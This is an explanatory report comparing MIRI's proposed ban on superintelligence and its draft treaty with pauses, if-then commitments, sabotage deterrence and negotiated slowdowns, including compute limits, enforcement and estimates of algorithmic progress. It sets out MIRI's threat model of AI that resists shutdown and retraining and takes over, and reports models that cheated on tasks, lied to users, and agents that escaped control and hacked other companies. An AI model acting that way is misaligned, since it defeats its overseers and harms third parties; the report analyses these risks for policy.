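# MIRI's proposed ban on superintelligence compared with pauses, deterrence and joint projects

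## The proposals and the problem they address

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants the world to stop developing more advanced AI until researchers know how to make it safe. In 2025 it published a book making this demand, followed by a draft treaty. Other groups share much of this worry but propose different responses: a shorter pause, a stop that begins only when a danger sign appears, threats of sabotage, a single international laboratory, or a slowdown that the United States and China negotiate. All of these proposals respond to the technical problem that developers may build AI nobody can control, and the political problem that no developer wants to be the only one to stop.

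### Superintelligence and alignment

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that substantially outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, from physics to persuasion to military planning. Nobody has built it. It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs at about human level across cognitive tasks. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), predicts that AGI will come first. It treats AGI as dangerous partly because AGI could do the research that leads to superintelligence.

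Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the instructions and can find the faulty line. A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers (the "weights") that an automated training process adjusts until the outputs score well. Engineers choose the process and the data, but they do not write the weights and mostly cannot interpret them. A developer can therefore test how a model behaves but cannot inspect it to confirm which goals produce that behavior.

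*The Problem*, MIRI's long statement of its case, divides the problem of aligning AI into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that stays harmless when a very capable system pursues it literally. Inner alignment means getting the chosen goal into the system at all, which MIRI thinks is the more basic problem. MIRI compares this to evolution, which shaped human brains only for passing on genes but produced humans who want sugar and fat. Those cravings went along with good nutrition until people learned to manufacture junk food. Training could likewise leave an AI with goals that match its developers' wishes only while conditions resemble those in training.

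A system that can finish long, difficult projects has to keep pursuing its goal when it meets obstacles. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which constantly revises its plans but keeps the same goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore tend to gather resources and stop people from switching it off or retraining it, even without hatred or a survival instinct. This could lead to human extinction, because the system could put the air, water, sunlight and food that humans depend on to other uses. It would also have a reason to get rid of humans, who could build a second superintelligence to compete with it.

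Finally, MIRI argues that the system would win. It asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, or about two hundred years of work every week. MIRI concedes that physical experiments would not speed up as much, but it expects such minds to find ways around much of the waiting.

Engineers normally solve problems like this by trial and error. MIRI thinks this won't work here, because an AI's good behavior when it has no real chance of taking over is weak evidence of how it will behave when it does, and a failure at that point may leave nobody to learn from it.

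This argument is about systems that do not exist yet, and several of its steps could be wrong. A Lawfare review calls the thesis of MIRI's book unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system arrives. The third question matters a good deal for the rival proposals, since several of them depend on using that period well.

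Estimates of the danger vary widely. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Scher and colleagues argue for their treaty without relying on that figure. They report that many experts think the chance is around 10%, and argue that even this is far more than governments tolerate from nuclear power or any other industry. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a one-in-ten chance to an "extremely bad" result such as extinction, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at every task. All of these numbers are opinions, since there is no record of past superintelligences to check them against.

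### The race problem

Some of the people building AI accept much of this. Scher and colleagues note that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25%. The usual explanation for why such people continue is the race problem, in which each developer fears that stopping alone would hand the lead to others. Developers might all prefer that everyone stop, yet none of them stops first. Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part because he believes the race would happen without him.

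The fear has some basis. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but didn't restrict anyone else, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These are guesses about how long others would take to match the leading models of 2025. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how far those models were from superintelligence.

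The same reasoning operates between countries, and companies with a commercial interest in it have promoted it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology executives pressed the case against China. Alex Karp of the defense contractor Palantir argued that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI three to one. Both companies won large Pentagon contracts in the same period, which is a reason to discount some of the alarm, though even a poorly founded fear can keep a race going.

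If the first country to build superintelligence gets to use it, then stopping is a sacrifice and cheating on an agreement could bring a huge advantage. MIRI thinks that country would gain nothing, because a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill its builder along with everyone else. A leader who fully believed this would have little reason to cheat, but one who half believed it would still be tempted, and would suspect the other side of being tempted too. This is why so much of the debate is about verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

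### What makes AI more capable

Anyone who wants to halt AI has to act on what drives it. One driver is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, and sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so governments have something expensive and physical to count.

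The other driver is better algorithms, which achieve the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a model needs C operations today, an equally capable one needs about C/3ⁿ after n years. For DeepSeek-R1, that is about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP after three years and 1.6 × 10²² after five, less than half a percent of the original figure. Some advances come in sudden jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. A fixed limit on compute therefore allows more capable models every year, even if everyone obeys it.

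Human researchers have made most of these improvements so far. Automated AI research means AI systems designing their successors with little or no human work. It could speed up progress sharply because a better AI does better research, which produces a still better AI. Scher and colleagues think this loop might lead from automated research to substantially superhuman AI in months or a few years.

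By late 2026 part of this was already happening. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

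The figure of two is uncertain, though. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Outsiders also cannot easily check the figure because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

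Even so, the finding greatly shortened some forecasters' timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before the update, the forecaster who expected it soonest had given even odds of it arriving before 2029.

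Developers also lost control of AI systems in practice that year. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped control inside OpenAI in May, got onto the internet and were hacking other companies by July. The agents were nowhere near superintelligent, and people regained control of them, but their developers had not intended any of this.

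### MIRI and the rival proposals

MIRI now proposes a ban on superintelligence, but it was founded to bring smarter-than-human AI about sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky started it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Within about three years Yudkowsky had decided that aligning such an AI would be a serious problem, and the institute began working on it. By 2020 its leaders had become pessimistic that this research would succeed in time. In 2023, after ChatGPT's success, they shifted much of their effort to warning politicians and the public.

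In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller and got mixed reviews. The book's online notes, *Shut It Down*, call a long global ban on advanced AI development "the only real path forward". Scher and colleagues followed with a draft treaty in November. In this report, "the ban" means MIRI's proposal in these two documents. A "halt" means anything that stops AI capabilities from advancing, whatever its length or cause, so it includes both bans and pauses.

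The main rivals, in order of date:

- **March 2023:** an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months.
- **From 2023:** AI companies began to adopt if-then commitments, which are promises to stop or add safeguards if a stated dangerous capability appears.
- **2023 and 2024:** several researchers proposed a joint project, one internationally run effort that builds advanced AI in place of competing ones.
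- **March 2025:** Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter each other's bids for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage them.
- **October 2025:** a public statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it.
- **July 2026:** AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended Plan A, a negotiated slowdown in which AI development continues below a ceiling that the parties raise in steps, delaying superintelligence to 2040.

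### Five questions to ask of any halt

Two plans can both be called a "pause", "ban" or "moratorium" and have little else in common. For example, suppose four countries fish the same stock of cod, the catch shrinks every year, and their ministers announce a moratorium. A boat owner would want to know five things about it.

1. **What starts it?** This is the trigger, the event or measurement that begins the halt. The ministers could close the fishery on Monday, or they could agree to close it in any year when a survey finds too few adult fish. The second plan keeps boats working for now, but it fails if the survey is wrong or comes too late.
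2. **What does it cover?** It might cover cod alone, or every kind of net that catches cod by accident. It might also forbid building bigger boats. If it does not, the fleet that sails on reopening day could be twice the size of the one that stopped.
3. **What ends it?** This is the lifting condition, what must be true before the halt may end. A two-year closure ends on schedule even if the cod have not come back. A closure that lasts until the stock recovers could go on for decades.
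4. **What enforces it?** The options run from trust, through port inspections and fines, to a navy that seizes boats. Each country also needs some way of knowing what the other three fleets are doing at night.
5. **May anyone keep fishing?** The ministers might exempt small village boats, or a research ship, or a single fleet that all four countries own together.

The answers affect one another. If village boats may keep fishing, inspectors have to distinguish them from commercial boats repainted to look like them. If the condition for lifting the ban is vague, the country with the most idle boats will soon argue that fish stocks have recovered.

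Ministers who close a cod fishery too late may get another chance if enough fish survive to breed, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, a halt to AI development that starts too late cannot be tried again.

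## What MIRI's ban would prohibit, and for how long

The most detailed version of the ban is the model agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. Its fifteen articles borrow heavily from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, and its drafters describe its numbers as best guesses. In Article I, each country promises not to build superintelligence, not to let anyone under its jurisdiction build it, and not to allow work that brings it materially closer. The last promise matters most in practice because nobody knows how far today's systems are from superintelligence, and if countries banned only the finished product, a developer could still build it by accident.

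"Closer" is too vague for an inspector to enforce, so the other articles turn it into limits on training compute, concentrations of chips and certain kinds of research. Under Article II, if a developer breaks the training limits without permission, the other countries assume that it is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what it intended.

### Limits on training

The rules depend on how many operations a developer uses to train a model:

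| Type of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Any training up to 10²² FLOP | Free, with no report or approval |
| Any training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports it first, and US and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |

Post-training is further training of an existing model to make it more helpful or better at reasoning. The treaty sets a separate, lower limit for it because many powerful models already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download some of these, and a treaty can't undo their release, but it can limit how much people improve them.

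The main limit of 10²⁴ is well below the leading models of 2025. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, used about five times as much. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement puts about 30 models above 10²⁵ as of 2025, starting with GPT-4. So the ban would go further than freezing AI at its present level, since no company could legally repeat the training run that produced GPT-4. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made its signatories scrap dozens of large warships they already had.

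The drafters set the limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP partly to allow for better algorithms. If algorithmic progress keeps cutting the compute needed by a factor of three each year, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 with 10²⁴ FLOP about 15 months after its release, a point that passed in spring 2026. At that rate, a government that adopted the same limit today would allow more capable models than the drafters did in 2025.

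A developer who wants to train a model in the middle band must hand over all the training code and let officials see the data under supervision. An American and a Chinese inspector must then both approve the run in writing at the site. The developer may use only techniques from an approved list. Officials can ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if its behavior worries them. They can also make exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars and medical tools, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the United States or China objects.

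### Limits on chips

These rules would be easy to evade if developers could hide their chips. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or on one network would have to keep them at a registered site that inspectors can monitor. Countries would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters.

The 16-chip threshold comes from the training limits. Under realistic but optimistic assumptions, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, so 16 perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, someone with 16 unmonitored chips could quite easily reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP, in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. This is a reason to set the threshold lower, but Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips would already be hard to find.

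### Restricted research and what stays legal

Article VIII restricts research that would let AI improve without more compute, or that would make cheating easier. This includes better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. An international office sorts this research into two classes. Scientists may continue "controlled" research if they let officials review it. Governments must stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing "banned" research. Each country sets its own penalties. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

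The agreement would allow and encourage research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modeling and robots for particular tasks. People could also keep using the chatbots that exist when the agreement takes effect, as long as inspectors can check that the chips running them are doing nothing else.

The boundary will cause arguments, because a method that makes a model better at chemistry may also improve its general reasoning, and the international office would have to decide which effect counts. MIRI's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* describes the overall effect more bluntly. It concludes that, since nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds are, preventing superintelligence for decades "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely". Both descriptions fit the same policy if "AI research" means work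 on more capable general systems, which is what the leading AI companies mostly do.

The agreement would let existing models keep running because Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up progress toward superintelligence just by running. That assumption now looks doubtful, since METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI was already speeding up AI research by late 2026. Scher and colleagues had warned that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors have to control what people use it for as well as what they train, which takes more intrusive monitoring. As a fallback, the agreement requires owners to switch off any group of chips if inspectors cannot tell what it is doing. In late 2026 inspectors might need to use that power much more often than the drafters expected.

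### A university laboratory and a frontier company

A university laboratory with 16 H100 chips, about as many as MIRI would expect at a well-funded one, could keep them on its own premises because the rules cover clusters larger than 16. It could train a model to find tumors in scans, using 10²¹ FLOP, in under a day without telling anyone. It could also download gpt-oss-120B, run it, and adapt it to hospital records with a small amount of further training.

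Now the laboratory plans a run of 5 × 10²² FLOP, which would take its chips about five weeks. The run falls in the middle band, so the laboratory must submit its code and wait for the two inspectors. If it buys a seventeenth H100, the whole cluster comes under the chip rules. The laboratory would probably have to move all 17 to a monitored data center and use them over the internet, as many researchers already do with rented chips.

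Then a doctoral student at the laboratory discovers a way to train general-purpose models with half the compute. She used only a few hours of computing time, far below any limit, but the research rules still apply to her discovery. She would have to report it, and if officials class it as banned, she could not publish it, teach it or keep working on it.

A frontier company with 100,000 H100s in one data center can reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours. If its next model needs 10²⁶ FLOP, about 12 days of work for the whole cluster, the company has to cancel it because it would use a hundred times the limit. The company can still sell access to its existing models and improve them, but each round of post-training may use no more than 10²³ FLOP, or about 17 minutes of the cluster's time, and any round above 10²² FLOP needs both inspectors' approval.

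Under MIRI's proposed ban, an AI company would keep its data center and chips, with inspectors on site. Its researchers could move to narrow applications or to safety work that does not make AI more capable. American and Chinese officials would probably interview those who had worked on restricted topics, and might also place auditors inside the company. Most of the company's work could continue, but it could no longer build each new model to be more capable than the last.

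### Who decides, and who enforces the rules

The United States and China would run the agreement through a two-member Executive Council, which would act only when both agree. Other countries could join the agreement, and the Council could add members, but at first only these two would vote. A technical body below the Council would keep the limits up to date, and either member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

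The double veto prevents either government from loosening the ban alone. But it also weakens the ban, which Scher and colleagues do not discuss. Surprise inspections of suspicious sites need the Council's approval too, so either government could block one on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies and satellites, which it is allowed and expected to use under the agreement.

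If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make a country give up chips, or call for sanctions. Countries outside the agreement would have trouble buying AI chips or the machines that make them. MIRI argues that the ban can work without every country signing, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing can detect and deter most outsiders.

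Article XII covers what happens when these measures fail. If a country has credible evidence that anyone is building superintelligence, or is about to, it may take "protective actions", whether or not the target has signed. If there is time, it should first try trade restrictions, freezing assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and why, limit harm to civilians, and stop once the threat is gone. It may not use the attack to take territory or change a government.

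A country may act on its own judgment here, and the Council reviews the action afterward. The other countries agree in advance not to retaliate against a measured attack. Taken literally, these terms would let China bomb an American data center if the American government let a company train a forbidden model there, and the United States would have promised not to retaliate. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise. Scher and colleagues include the right to act mainly as a deterrent, much as MAIM's advocates do with sabotage, and hope the promise would never be tested.

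A country may legally leave the agreement but would gain very little by doing so. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. If it tries to build superintelligence after leaving, Article XII still applies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge finding no real precedent for such strict exit terms, and note that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

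### How the book and its online draft differ

MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is on the book's website, sets the chip limit at 16 H100-equivalents. A note in the draft explains that this is twice the limit of eight that the book calls clearly safe, but MIRI thinks 16 is probably still safe for some time. The model agreement also uses 16, but mentions eight as a possible tighter limit.

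The online draft and the model agreement share the same training limits, the same twelve-month notice and nearly the same article on force. They differ mainly in who holds power:

| | Online draft | Model agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 countries, most decisions by majority | US and China at first, both must agree |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Goes ahead if officials do not respond within 30 days, though they can extend the wait | Needs written approval from both inspectors |
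| Research restrictions | Any improvement to the methods behind leading models, and all AI research outside machine learning | Improvements that significantly advance general AI or sharply cut its cost |
| Changing the main text | Any member country can block it | US and China decide together |

The online draft is designed for a time when many governments have recognized the danger, so it gives many of them a vote. The model agreement requires only slight trust between two governments, which makes it easier to imagine but leaves everyone else with much less say. It is stricter than the online draft about training runs and covers research more narrowly.

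### Is the ban unconditional?

The limits in MIRI's proposed agreement would apply to everyone as soon as it took effect, including developers with excellent safety records. Countries would not wait for an accident, a failed safety test or a model that crosses a capability threshold.

The ban does have an end, although MIRI expects it to be a long way off. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to last until building superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. A halt of five years might reduce the risk a good deal, in their view, but might also be too short. They suggest these lifting conditions:

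- Alignment researchers have a track record, several years long, of solving the problems in their field.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent people from misusing AI or spreading dangerous systems.
- A globally monitored project exists to develop AI, and it proceeds with due caution.

World leaders might add others, such as a plan for mass unemployment or a way to keep a few people from gaining too much power.

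These conditions are vague. Scher and colleagues do not specify how many years the track record should cover, or who has to agree that the methods work. A deeper problem is that a method for aligning superintelligence is hard to test when nobody is allowed to build one. Researchers could test it on weaker systems, but MIRI itself argues that good behavior in weaker systems is poor evidence about stronger ones. A government that fully accepts that argument may never consider the second condition met.

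The conditions also have no legal force, because they appear only in the explanation that comes with the agreement. The text that countries would sign gives the agreement "unlimited duration" and contains no test for ending it. Legally, the ban would end whenever the United States and China agreed to end it, whatever their reasons. They could also undo it without formally abolishing it, by letting the technical body gradually raise the training limits.

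One objection to the ban is therefore that it has no exit plan. A LessWrong commenter discussing the agreement by Scher and colleagues was unconvinced by this objection, because the agreement creates a governing body that can change the rules. That does provide a way out, but two rival governments would still have to negotiate the terms later, when one may be much keener to resume than the other. MIRI deliberately left the question open in the online draft because it thought that agreeing on how AI development should eventually continue would be an extra difficult step, and that countries could agree to stop the race without it.

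The fourth condition calls for a joint project, which is a little surprising because that is one of the main alternatives to a ban. But MIRI does not oppose superintelligence forever. Scher and colleagues write about making sure it is beneficial "when eventually developed", and they include a single monitored project among the things that should exist before the restrictions end. MIRI disagrees with supporters of an immediate joint project largely about timing, since it wants the alignment problem solved before any such project approaches superintelligence.

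### The staged path to adoption

Neither government is close to signing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and they outline six stages by which it might develop. They call this a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would jointly declare that neither country will be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. Each country would also start tracking its own AI chips. In the second stage, they would set up secure lines of communication, tell each other about their most important AI systems once a year, and give warning of very large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate binding limits and test whether inspectors can verify them. The full agreement would come only in the fourth stage. In the fifth, researchers would work on alignment while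 governments prepare for the economic and political effects of superintelligence. The last stage would be the "safe implementation of superintelligence".

This makes the ban's start less absolute than its text suggests. During the first two stages, companies could keep training larger models, as long as the largest runs came with a warning. The agreement contains no trigger, but governments may well need one before they adopt it, and MIRI thinks an alarming crisis or near miss could finally move them to act. MIRI's earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, openly favored a gradual approach, which meant first building an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI, and halting "at some point in the future".

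Some governments might prefer to begin with small steps that keep a shutdown possible without starting one. In the notes to the online draft, MIRI advises against this because it thinks the situation is already out of hand and doubts that it will become much clearer before it is too late.

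## Why MIRI thinks nothing weaker is enough

Scher and colleagues admit that the ban is expensive. It would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, expose some secrets to foreign inspectors and create powers that a government could abuse. They also say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They defend the ban anyway because they think cheaper plans would not reliably stop someone from building superintelligence too early. Their case comes down to five premises, and each one adds something to the ban:

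1. Nobody can align a superintelligence with present methods, so the ban covers careful developers as well as reckless ones.
2. Nobody can tell in advance which training run crosses into danger, so the limits are low and apply from the start.
3. A superintelligence built anywhere endangers everyone, so the halt must be global.
4. Better algorithms erode a limit on compute, so some research must stop too.
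5. Alignment may take decades, so the ban has no end date.

Most rival proposals are cheaper because they reject one of these premises or leave it out.

### Alignment with present methods

Developers cannot see which goals their training produces, and Scher and colleagues add that developers have failed at much easier problems. In 2025, people could still use prompts to get leading models to give answers that their developers had tried to block, and the models sometimes cheated on tasks and lied to users.

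MIRI also doesn't think licensing would work, because a regulator could order a company to align its superintelligence, but neither of them knows how to do it. Supporters of an immediate joint project, by contrast, hope that one careful laboratory without competitors could learn how in time.

Some researchers think current methods may be good enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he expects current strategies to keep AI under human control. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

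MIRI answers that good behavior in systems too weak to take over proves little about stronger ones. But if MIRI counts cheating by today's systems as evidence for its view and discounts their good behavior, it is unclear what result could change its mind before someone builds a superintelligence.

### The unknown threshold

Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a halt that comes one training run too late would be much harder to enforce. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive, so a country would find it very hard to prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors would then have to watch every small cluster that could run the model, as well as the large sites that could train one.

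AI may also become catastrophically dangerous well before it reaches superintelligence. Barnett, who works at MIRI, puts a model in this category if it could substantially help build a more dangerous one, or if somebody could modify it to do so. Nobody can reliably predict when a training run will produce such a model, and governments might pass the point of no return without knowing it.

If-then commitments are incompatible with this premise because they rely on tests to find the line in time. Plan A requires a similar ability, because its parties must judge at each step how far they can safely raise the ceiling.

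Other people would pause only when AI reaches about human level, which they don't think would be catastrophically dangerous, and then use that AI for safety research. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, replies that stopping then would be harder than stopping now. Barnett gives some reasons to agree. By then more people may depend on AI, AI companies may have more political influence, and more chips may be where inspectors can't find them.

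But Barnett's own recommendation is milder than the ban. Governments would take fairly cheap steps now so that they can still stop AI development later. A government that accepts that the threshold is unknown but doubts that alignment is so hard could take only those steps.

### Why the halt must be global

In its May 2025 research agenda, MIRI assumes that a Chinese superintelligence would be about as bad as an American one, because either would probably be misaligned. This is why the ban has to apply to countries that never signed it.

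Supporters of an American national project reject this premise. They want the US government to build superintelligence before China does and then control AI development everywhere. If MIRI is wrong and the winner could align its system, it would matter a great deal who won. But part of the premise would still hold, because other countries would have reason to fear a winner that could shut down their AI projects and perhaps force them to accept its rule.

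The halt might not have to be global at first. MIRI has considered having the United States halt first and use its lead to negotiate a wider halt. That lead is perhaps six months, so the negotiations would have to be quick.

### Why research has to stop too

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a capability would need 1/243 (1/3⁵) as much compute after five years. The treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then be enough for capabilities that now need about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, sixty times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. The 16 H100 chips that anyone may keep without inspection would do the work of about 3,900 today.

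Governments could try to keep up with algorithmic progress by cutting the limits to a third every year, but the 16-chip limit would fall to a single chip after two and a half years. After that, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong to try. They also worry that a sudden advance such as the transformer could make the limits fail with less warning than steady progress would give.

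The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of language models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, all between about three- and fourfold a year. Other recent estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16- to 60-fold progress a year among models from 2023 to 2025, and expects about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

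At the low end, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much individual improvements help. Epoch AI works out that their results imply about 2.2 times a year for training runs of around 10²³ FLOP. These differences matter a lot after five years:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | After five years, 16 chips match | Time until 16 chips match 100,000 |
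|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | Gundlach and colleagues, as Epoch AI reads them | about 880 | 11 years |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | about 3,900 | 8 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 1.6 million | just under 4 years |
| 20 times | MIRI | 51 million | about 3 years |

The last two rows are probably too alarming as forecasts for a world under a ban. MIRI's higher figure measures how little it costs later developers to match a capability that someone has already reached. Some do this by training on a stronger model's output, and under a ban there would be no new stronger models to learn from. Developers can also train a model to do well on the tests these estimates rely on. Still, most of the recent evidence suggests that three is a cautious figure for past progress.

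A better objection, from Gundlach and colleagues, is that a limit on compute might slow algorithmic progress by itself. They tried to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time, and found that the ones they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help more as training runs get larger. For example, an older design called an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

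If that pattern holds, much of the apparent progress from new ideas comes from a few old ideas that yield larger gains as companies spend more on compute. Under a fixed compute limit, those gains would stop growing. But the experiments were tiny, and Epoch AI notes that the conclusions extrapolate from them across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the measured progress comes from better training data, which a ban on algorithm research could fail to cover.

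Many algorithmic improvements take little compute to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with eight H100s, which is half the number the treaty leaves uninspected. The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight older chips, and their experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 250 times less than the treaty's reporting threshold for a training run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise concludes that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop language models from improving.

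Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments and much of the later testing at full scale, so it understates how much compute the researchers used. Their experiments were also growing about 2.5 times larger each year, so limits on compute may slow such research more in future.

The two findings are compatible, because an idea can take little compute to find and still help only in a large training run. Under a limit on compute alone, researchers could keep collecting such ideas, and anyone who broke the limit could use them all at once. So MIRI is probably right that a long halt has to restrict research, although a limit on compute may stay effective for longer than the threefold figure implies.

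A short halt doesn't require limits on research. At a threefold reduction per year, six months of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.7, so the 2023 letter could reasonably ask companies to pause training but not research. Barnett thinks a halt of more than a few months would need at least some research limits. But limits on human researchers would do much less once AI systems could do the research themselves, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI systems have already begun to do so.

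### How long the halt must last

MIRI doesn't know how long alignment will take, and has written of a moratorium lasting "years, decades, or centuries". Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially, but they prepare for decades in case five years is not enough. They add that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would need years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse of AI and the concentration of power.

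This is a better argument for leaving out an end date than for promising a ban of several decades. If a five-year pause expired before the work was done, the United States and China would have to agree to renew it, and either could refuse. Under an open-ended ban, they would have to agree before restarting. The 2023 letter drops this premise by asking for only six months, and Plan A would wait less time than MIRI, aiming for superintelligence in 2040.

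A long halt has its own danger, called compute overhang. Unused computing power builds up while AI development is stopped, and developers can use all of it as soon as the halt ends. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns that capabilities could then jump almost overnight. People would expect this jump, so they might extend the halt indefinitely.

MIRI's model agreement is exposed to this problem because it lets factories keep making AI chips, as long as the chips go to monitored sites. The notes to MIRI's book discuss stopping the production of new AI chips, which would limit the overhang. Scher and colleagues also considered dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that wanted to break the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the milder version so that people could keep using existing AI, but this also means a government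 could restart quickly, legally or otherwise.

### Letting AI do the alignment research

A much shorter halt might be enough if AI systems could do the alignment research. OpenAI once had a team working toward this, and it is a main goal of one of Anthropic's research teams.

In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, Josh Clymer argues that the first such systems would only need to carry out research projects of about a year and follow instructions while doing so. They would not need to be smarter than the best human scientists. Developers could run thousands of copies, which would build a slightly more capable successor and check that it was trustworthy. The successor would do the same for the next one, so no system would have to align something vastly smarter than itself.

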